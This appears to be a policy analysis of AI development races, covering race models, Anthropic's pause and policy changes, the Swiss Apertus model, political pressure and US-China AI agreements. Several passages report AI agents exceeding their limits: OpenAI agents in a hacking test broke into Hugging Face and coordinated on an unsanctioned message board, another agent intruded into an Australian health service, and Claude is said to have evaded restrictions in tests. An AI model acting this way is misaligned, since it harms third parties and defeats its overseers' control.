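*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which customers can reject unsafe products. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe developer may be found out and lose all its customers. A developer that doubled its speed by ignoring safety would take two thirds of the market against a safe rival, instead of half, if it weren't found out. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, a chance of exposure above one in four would make ignoring safety less profitable on average. So customers can deter developers from cutting safety if they can tell which products are unsafe. They can more easily notice that a chatbot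 makes things up than that a future system carries a small risk of loss of control.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks market forces already encourage some responsible practices, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press. Amodei is describing his own company's virtues, but he also concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that a company at the front speeds up the whole field.

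Liability would require developers to compensate the people they harm, so they would bear more of the risk they create. This would narrow the gap that Gan describes. But no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or destroyed the legal system.

A minimum safety standard can lead a developer to choose more safety than the standard requires. In the earlier example, the leader is ahead by 0.2 at e = 0.5 and chooses safety of 0.4. If a regulator forbids both teams to go below 0.5, the follower can no longer win by cutting safety further, so the leader can choose 0.7 without being overtaken. This works only if the rule binds the follower too, and one government cannot ensure that when the follower is in another country.

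The models also assume that safety work always slows development. Safety work sometimes improves the product, since a business has little use for an AI agent that ignores its instructions.

### Pledges and delays in 2026

The most public test of the models came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped an implied commitment to pause development if it could not keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer paused while others went ahead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

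The policy's new commitments are close to the theory. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Its position is then like that of the leader in the 2013 model, which can be as safe as its lead allows. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures, and delay if it has to, as a player would in an assurance game.

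Competition only partly explains this change, and the original pledge was conditional. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor reached the same danger point without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic did not weaken the protections already in force, and it says the situation it fears has not yet arisen. It also had its own reason to want the change, because the old policy gave it an incentive not to announce that a model had reached a danger threshold. Such an announcement would have triggered expensive measures or even a pause.

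Williams and Freund came to view the new policy fairly positively, because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will follow. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and could now weaken their own without adding anything in return. If they do, the result will closely resemble the downward steps in the 2013 model.

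In the autumn two developers held back new models, which the prisoner's dilemma rules out. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

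If racing were always the best choice, neither company would have waited, so the prisoner's dilemma is too crude to describe them. The 2013 model fits Anthropic's delay better. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei noted that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a lead of a few months could delay for six weeks and still be ahead. Amodei has also proposed that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next, while Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days on its own. This roughly matches the theory's prediction that a company acting alone will do only a fraction of what it would accept under a common rule.

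The delay may not slow Anthropic much either. It has kept releasing updated versions of its existing models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although Amodei describes the delays as costly. A few weeks earlier, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

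OpenAI's decision fits the models less well. The company was concerned about unauthorised behaviour, which is a product defect as well as a public danger. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, another misbehaving model could have driven away customers and brought new regulation. The models leave out these consequences, which seem to have influenced the decision.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, even though the company had just agreed to slow down for six weeks. Investors may value safety, or they may think six weeks is too short to matter. The rise is also hard to interpret because it covers a single day's trading, eleven days after the company went public, and followed a weekend of unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

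A harder test of the 2013 model would be a delay that makes a developer lose its lead. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but the model already predicts that a careful leader will give up part of its lead. If a rival overtakes Anthropic in January and Anthropic still extends the delay, the model's prediction will have been wrong.

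## Public-good AI and how governments could be pushed towards it

A government that gave up on winning the AI race would still need an AI policy. People who favour public-good AI mostly agree that the government should pay for public compute and open models, steer AI towards health and science, buy AI only on terms that serve the public, and make developers meet safety duties.

Some governments have started to provide public compute. Early in 2024 the United States launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which the National Science Foundation and ten other federal agencies give researchers data and compute. The European Union has had a network of public supercomputers since 2018, although the Financial Times' *AI is too important to be monopolised* argues that it has made too little use of them. These efforts are small compared with private investment. The American government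 put $3.3 billion into AI in 2022, while industry was investing tens of billions a year. The article also argues that public compute has to be combined with antitrust, and that governments should spend less with the largest technology companies, even on projects with a public purpose. A government that rented its public compute from Amazon or Microsoft would be paying the companies whose power it meant to offset.

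Governments also have a less visible tool in the terms they set when buying AI. A ministry can insist that its data stay on machines it controls and that it can switch suppliers without starting again. Safety duties might include testing before release, reporting serious incidents and giving independent examiners access.

Safety duties are hard to apply to open models. A developer cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them, and anyone with the skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This matters little while public models are far behind the frontier, but would matter more if they caught up.

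### Apertus as a test case

Apertus, the Swiss model mentioned earlier, shows how far a small, rich country can get with public money. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Along with the parameters, they published the training code and data, which companies that release open-weight models rarely do.

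*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. Training the larger version used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once, about 6 million chip-hours in all, and 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier models applies only above 10²⁶ operations, about 15 times as many.

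Apertus also had a modest budget. CSCS contributed more than 10 million chip-hours on its Alps supercomputer to Apertus and related research, according to Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company and one of the project's funders. Swissinfo's *Как искусственный интеллект изменит Швейцарию в 2026 году* puts federal funding for the wider programme at 20 million francs up to 2028. Stino's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz* cites Swiss press reports that the main training run cost about 7 million francs and Alps itself 100 million. If the figure for Alps is right, the supercomputer cost little more than a hundredth of the $10 billion that Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI.

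Public funding did not make the Apertus project independent of the companies and countries that dominate AI. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), says Switzerland was fortunate to have bought its Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. The team wrote a charter of eleven principles for the model's behaviour, then used a model made by Alibaba to grade how well Apertus's answers on controversial subjects followed the charter. Arab News reports that Amazon's cloud was one of the providers when an international coalition pooled compute to offer Apertus to users around the world.

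Apertus is well behind the best commercial models. In its developers' own tests, the basic 70-billion-parameter version averaged 67.5% on general language understanding, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. It beat every other model in the comparison on one multilingual test. On factual knowledge it averaged 58.9%, against 66.7% for Llama 3.1 and 72.5% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Those two models were about a year old when Apertus came out, and neither was the best available by then. Federico Magnolfi, whose company Artificialy builds products on Apertus, estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch, according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* doesn't provide an independent figure, because it lists no score for the model on its index.

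Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can interpret images, handles four times as much text at once and reasons better. Artificialy still finds it weaker than other open-weight models at tasks where an AI agent must take several steps by itself.

Part of the gap comes from the project's principles. The team excluded material whose owners had opted out of AI training, even when they opted out after the text was collected. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that being truly open-source means going without some data, which affects performance. Commercial developers also learn from millions of users. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, calls feedback from real use the one ingredient open models have lacked. A partial remedy came in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton began offering Apertus in its assistant, Lumo,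 and passing on feedback that users volunteer (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026).

Public ownership did not make the model unusually safe either. On HarmBench, which tests whether models can be provoked into giving harmful answers, the larger Apertus failed 31.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for Llama 3.3 and 10.6% for Qwen2.5. Openness is the project's strongest claim, but *Apertus v1.5*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave the public summary of the new version's training data a C for transparency, partly because the summary contains little information on how the developers used web crawlers.

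### An alternative or a supplement

Whether Apertus is an alternative to commercial AI depends on the user. The canton of Ticino translates government documents with a version of the smaller model that Artificialy adapted for it. Its migration office handles personal papers in several languages and must keep them private, and Apertus is an alternative there because the office doesn't need a commercial provider. According to CSCS (2026), the Basel newsroom Bajour runs the model on its own machines to prepare local political news. Researchers at EPFL have used it as one basis for an open framework for medical AI.

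Others have considered Apertus and decided against using it. The Zurich agency Liip tested it in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city, but has not used it for clients. Liip's main complaint is that too much of what Apertus writes is not supported by the documents it is given. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, has recorded more than four million downloads, but downloads don't measure how much the model is used. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community, knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project.

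Schlag says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Anyone can download it, so it is a public good in the economist's sense as well as public-good AI. But people who need the most capable model will still go to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Ticino translating its own documents gives those companies no reason to slow down.

Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan, who wrote the Arab News article, want to close the gap with an "Airbus for AI". Middle powers would pool money, energy and talent in an international laboratory that trained open models for everyone to build on, much as European governments created an aircraft maker to challenge Boeing in the 1970s. This is the most serious proposal for making public AI a full alternative, and it would cost far more than Apertus did. Taylor and Tan do not discuss the danger of adding a competitor, as Airbus did. In most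 of the race models, another team close to the leader makes every team cut more safety. A public laboratory at the frontier would reduce the danger only if its founders bound it to be careful even when it was falling behind.

Public AI, at the scale tried so far, supplements the frontier companies. It can free particular users from depending on them and give governments their own experts, but the race continues. To change the race, governments would also have to restrain the companies, and someone would have to push governments to do it.

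### Pressure from voters, staff and senators

Polls find plenty of concern about AI. In June 2026 a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that 63% of Americans would rather ban AI outright than leave it unregulated, and that nearly 80% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the results without quoting the questions. Both results, as reported, compare a policy with no regulation, so the 63% is not the share of Americans who want a ban. It may well include people who want moderate rules but would choose a ban over no rules. Like the Future of Life Institute's poll, the survey does not show how many people would change their vote over AI.

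Employees have more direct leverage than voters, because the companies compete to hire them. In July 2026 staff at the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to help build an international mechanism for slowing development. More than 1,200 people had signed by 10 August. They argued that competition prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone, as the race models also predict. Amodei has since made the case for pacing in two essays, so the idea has support at the top of at least one company, though nobody can tell how much the letter influenced him.

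In August, Senator Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, telling them to pause. Stanciuc (2026), in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, points out that each company had already promised to stop or slow down if its systems became too risky to control. Sanders told them to "stand by your words" and added that if they did not act, he and his colleagues in the Senate would.

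The letter cannot have caused OpenAI to slow the release of its Astra model, because OpenAI had done so the week before, after its own tests could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill. In late November Sanders was still asking Congress to pause advanced AI development.

Incidents have had quicker effects. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, according to Axios. A Federal Trade Commission investigation of the AI companies became public in September, but Axios reports that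 it had begun before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done.

The attack also gave critics a concrete example. Senator Elizabeth Warren later cited similar incidents as a reason to distrust the companies' safety tests. The attack did not lead to a federal law.

### Obstacles inside government

Lobbying is the most familiar obstacle, as in the campaign against California's SB 1047, which included warnings about China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, but those warnings may not have been the deciding factor. His stated objection was that the bill judged models by their size rather than by how people used them.

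Dependence on the companies' expertise is harder to fix. Officials learned of Astra's possible danger because OpenAI ran the tests and told the White House. Most of what the public knows about Claude evading restrictions during tests comes from Anthropic. The companies deserve credit for these disclosures, but they still decide what to measure and when to report it. Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that Senator Mark Kelly wants independent examiners inside the companies.

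Examiners need to know how large models are built, and few people outside the companies do. Apertus could help even if it never catches up with the companies' models. SATW says that Apertus is meant partly to train specialists, and that few students anywhere get to work on a modern AI model as those in Zurich and Lausanne do. A government with its own model builders would find it easier to judge what companies tell it.

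Investors are a newer obstacle. In late October, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, Warren wrote to Amodei that the listing would turn millions of Americans with retirement savings in index funds into shareholders. Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* reports that she wanted more scrutiny of the risks before they became entangled with public markets. Her reasoning also implies a political problem. Once voters' retirement savings depend on AI shares, a rule that cuts the companies' profits also cuts those savings, and voters will complain to their legislators.

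Public shareholders could instead push AI companies towards caution. Warren's letter notes that public pension funds have raised concerns about Anthropic's risks to society, and shareholders can press a company directly. Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed training its next model, so investors do not always punish caution. But Sanders's proposed public fund would face the same conflict as the pension funds, because higher company profits would let it pay a larger dividend.

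The most important obstacle at present is President Trump, who has rejected calls for federal regulation of AI and said that the industry can police itself. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has some substance, since outside auditors are close to what Kelly asked for. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that found the auditor inconvenient could leave, and in the race models a company that falls behind has the strongest reason to do so.

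### Binding rules so far

Public concern has not yet produced a binding federal law in the United States, and the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 did not immediately change that. Later that month, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. Kelly, Sanders, Brian Schatz and Chris Van Hollen called for immediate action, and Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to wait until 2027.

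All four senators caucus with the Democrats. Mills leaves open whether fear of losing control of AI will become a defining issue in the party's 2028 presidential primary, but Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible candidate, has already outlined a plan for regulation. While Trump is president, any bill he vetoed would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law.

The European Union does have binding rules on AI, but they have little to do with the current alarm about it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU has since postponed some of the Act's main requirements.

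The clearest change is in the American states. A year after his veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. Public concern probably helped, though California's law also drew on a report by experts Newsom convened after the veto. Trump opposes such laws, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

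Unlike the White House accord, SB 53 is binding, but it requires little. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and the state has no power to stop a release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, for companies that investors value at more than a trillion dollars.

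## What international agreements could contain and what has been agreed

California can fine OpenAI but not Alibaba, so a rule that covers developers in both the United States and China needs an agreement between governments. Such agreements could range from a telephone hotline to a jointly owned laboratory, and the more modest ones would not restrict the race itself.

### Five kinds of agreement

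| Agreement | The fear it removes | What a party gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | That an accident will look like an attack | Some secrecy about its own failures |
| Shared testing standards | That the rival's models are dangerous in ways nobody has checked | Some freedom to judge safety by its own methods |
| Ban on a particular use | That the rival will use AI in that way first | The same use for itself |
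| Limit on the pace or scale of training | That the rival will pull ahead of a careful developer | Speed and, for the leader, perhaps part of its lead |
| Joint international laboratory | That the rival alone will own the most powerful AI | Its own separate programme at the frontier |

A hotline is useful only after something has gone wrong. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and disables part of a Chinese power network. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American machines and have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether it was deliberate. A prompt warning from Washington would give them a reason to wait if they believed it, but a government that had attacked on purpose could also call the attack an accident. Officials who have exchanged routine notices for years are more likely to trust an urgent one.

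Governments that share testing standards may agree only on methods, such as how to measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. They give up little by doing this, and much more if they agree that no developer may release a model that fails. Like the minimum standard in the 2013 race model, such a rule would let a leader be more careful, but a developer could still keep a model in-house and use it to build the next one.

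Bans work best when each side would prefer that nobody do what is banned. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants software to start a nuclear war, but each might hand more decisions to software if it thought the other had. A ban on that use could stop both, and it would barely restrict training, since an army and a hospital can build on the same general model.

Governments could slow the race directly by capping the computation used to train a model, or by making developers wait before using a new model to build its successor, as Amodei has proposed for the industry. Who gains depends on the form of the limit. If both countries accept the same ceiling, the one that is behind can catch up, and the leader loses its advantage. If both slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead, and the follower has less reason to sign. This problem of relative gains makes a limit on pace much harder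 to negotiate than a hotline.

A joint laboratory would avoid that problem by giving every member the same result. It would remove the fear of losing the race only if members also closed their own frontier programmes or bound them to the same rules. Otherwise the laboratory would be another competitor, as with the proposed "Airbus for AI". Members would also have to share a technology that they expect to bring both wealth and military power. CERN, the European physics laboratory that advocates often cite as a model, has never required this of its members.

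### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi established a dialogue on AI and promised a hotline for reporting incidents, but neither the United States nor China has shown that the hotline is working. The White House described the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and promised another exchange by November, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

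Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the work. According to China's Commerce Ministry, their first discussion of AI within the two countries' trade talks took place in New York. American and Chinese officials had met on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular series followed. The trade talks are held regularly, and both presidents care about them, but cooperation on AI safety now depends on a dispute over tariffs and chips. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue may stop too.

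The two governments have not said publicly what would trigger an alert or what they would tell each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, raised both questions when the White House announced the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found them still unanswered. The governments had also not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

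Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, expected different thresholds for an alert. Triolo expects one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face in July would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into part of an Australian government health data service would have met neither, because Australia is outside the arrangement and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

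Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants the channel to cover deliberate attacks with AI as well as accidents during research. A government is unlikely to announce its own attack, so in practice this would mean warning the other side about attacks by criminals or terrorists. She thinks news of a threat to nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

For the hotline to work, Triolo points out, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which reports to pass on. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports. Reports under California's SB 53 go to the state, and the White House accord is voluntary, so Washington might not learn of an incident it would need to warn Beijing about. Triolo also thinks the hotline would need its own technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes.

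Whether the November round took place depends on what counts as a round. The Korea Times thought the fact sheet probably meant the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen, where the leaders did discuss AI on 19 November. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported Bessent saying beforehand that the United States would use the occasion to seek a channel for reporting risks and an exchange on standards for testing models. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides would settle the channel's details in the following days. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session between officials, or any agreement, by the end of the month.

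On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The day before, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that he would not allow "globalist" regulation.

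The two statements are consistent if Trump objects to rules made by many countries but not to a bargain between two. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, makes a similar suggestion in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while the US keeps its technological advantage. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but Trump also said at the press conference that whoever wins in superintelligence wins, which supports Cui's reading.

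### Humans in military decisions

The understanding on military AI comes closest to a ban on a particular use, and the public knows of it mainly through Bessent. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [superintelligence] makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports the interview, in which he also worded the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

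The first promise covers every decision, including which drone fires at which truck. The second covers only the start of a major operation, so a general could approve an offensive and let software choose all the targets. Bessent did not define involvement either. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision, but may not have time to judge it.

China's own account is more general. Its state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints a version of this sentence beside Bessent's claim. Xi was recommending joint action on AI as a whole, and he did not mention weapons. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that he had made a similar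 proposal in Washington two months earlier, that the two sides jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would work in practice. China has not publicly committed itself to Bessent's account of the conversation, so nobody could accuse it of breaking its word, though his account may well be accurate and nothing Xi said contradicts it.

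Presidents Biden and Xi had already made a narrower but firmer promise in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The new understanding, if it holds, would extend the principle to conventional war, where armies have far more to gain from automation.

How much each side gives up depends on how strict the promise is. A Pentagon directive of 2012 already required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so the United States would give up little by making a loose promise. China might give up more under a strict one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He supports the understanding but wants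 clear rules on which decisions must stay with people, because commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Without such rules, each side still has to guess how far the other has automated, which is the security dilemma that Scharre described.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed the broadest agreement of 2026. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the G20, the group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

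- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Openness and independent checks are similar to a hotline and shared testing standards, but they also include the public. The last guardrail combines AI for the public good with preventing misuse.

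The guardrail on control could be very weak or very strong, and Burnham has not said which he intends. His proposal followed a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If governments took the guardrail literally, they would have to stop developers from building such systems until that evidence existed, so the compact would limit training. If the guardrail means only that developers should do their best, it adds little to what they already promise.

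So far the compact is one government's proposal. The institute is due to publish standards for discussion before the December G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. G20 leaders decide by consensus and their declarations are not legally binding, so Trump could block the wording in 2027 or sign it and ignore it.

The timetable is also slow. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham wants agreement during Britain's presidency but admits the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The institute says in its letter that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

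Meanwhile, Burnham is asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The binding measures in his announcement mostly protect British organisations from cyberattacks and do not restrict AI developers. His offer to share the institute's expertise with other countries may have more effect before 2027 than the compact itself, since few governments can test a frontier model on their own.

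### Worldwide and regional bodies

The United Nations has the widest membership of any body working on AI but requires the least of its members. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. The panel summarises research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI in an annual report, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The dialogue brings together governments, companies and researchers, and the Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and the resolution confines both to non-military AI. They are useful because governments that distrust each other's experts might accept the same account of the evidence. The United States has shown little enthusiasm even for this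 limited cooperation. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has gone furthest towards a legally binding agreement. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the European Union and the United States, then under President Biden, signed on the first day. China has not signed. The treaty will bind the states that ratify it, but it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. A year after it opened, it did not have enough ratifications to take effect.

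Parties to the convention must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban uses that do not. The rules apply fully to public authorities, but for private companies each state may choose other measures that serve the same aims. The convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. It might therefore cover a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it would not cover ordinary training, however large the model.

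In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries develop AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes President Xi Jinping's later proposals for an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil. These would give developing countries an alternative to costly or closed Western systems.

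China's offer may attract many governments because countries that joined would gain access to technology and give up very little. It may be a good way to provide AI as a public good, but it does not slow anyone's AI development, and the open-weight models China would share are hard to restrict later. The United States is unlikely to join while Trump opposes "globalist" regulation.

### The case for agreement

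Supporters of agreement argue first that an accident can hurt a country that took no part in the race. OpenAI's agents broke into an American company and an Australian government service, though neither country's government had chosen to compete with OpenAI. China and the United States therefore each have a selfish reason to want the other's laboratories to be careful. If both governments believed the danger was large enough, they would be in an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Exchanging information about risks might then matter more than it seems to, because it could change which game each side thinks it is in.

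That argument depends on what the leaders believe. In Shenzhen, Trump described AI as "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. Someone who thinks this will want a hotline but see no reason for a pause.

Supporters also point to nuclear weapons as a precedent for rivals cooperating against a shared danger while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, to reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding. Both went on building missiles for decades. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. However, these agreements came after people had seen what nuclear weapons do, and no AI accident has yet been comparable.

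The third argument is that small steps make larger ones possible. A hotline cannot work until companies have to report incidents, so agreeing to one gives both governments a reason to write reporting rules. Those rules would create offices with technical staff, who would have to agree with their counterparts abroad on what counts as an incident. Shared definitions would make it easier to write common tests, and governments need tests before they can say which models a limit on training should cover. Sisson expects no breakthroughs but thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts the relationship can produce much more than it did in September but still thinks dialogue can build confidence.

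Small steps can also take the place of larger ones. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute on China in Taiwan, says in bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that the three Trump-Xi summits of 2026 achieved Beijing's goal, "which was to keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was speaking of the whole relationship, including trade, but either side could also use a dialogue on AI to delay, looking responsible at home while its laboratories carried on as before.

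Events since September partly support each view. The two governments have moved from an agreement to talk to a claimed understanding about weapons and a promise of joint guardrails, but they have published no detailed commitments. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### Effect on development

None of these arrangements limits how large a model anyone may train or how fast. The September agreement covers warnings after an accident, the military understanding covers how AI is used, and the UN bodies produce reports and hold discussions. The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty among them, and it mostly excludes the research stage. No government has a joint laboratory with its main rival, and neither the United States nor China has proposed one.

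These agreements also leave most of the fear behind the race in place. The combined argument depends on agreements that let a government slow down without falling behind. The hotline addresses a different fear, that one side will mistake the other's accident for an attack. It is worth having and could prevent a war. But an official in Washington who worries that China will build superintelligence first has just as much reason to worry after the hotline opens, and OpenAI has just as much reason to worry about Anthropic.

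Testing is the most likely way for the present arrangements to become a real constraint. Bessent has said he expects to discuss checks on advanced systems before release, although China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention them. If "joint guardrails" came to mean that neither country's companies may release a model that fails an agreed test, both sides would have to give something up. Developers could still train such a model and use it in secret, so the two governments would next have to decide what to do about models that are never released.

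## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

A government could secretly break a limit on training, since a training run takes place inside a building and the finished model fits on a few hard drives. The chips are harder to hide, because a large run needs thousands of them and as much electricity as a small town. Most proposals for verification therefore concentrate on compute.

### What a verifier has to establish

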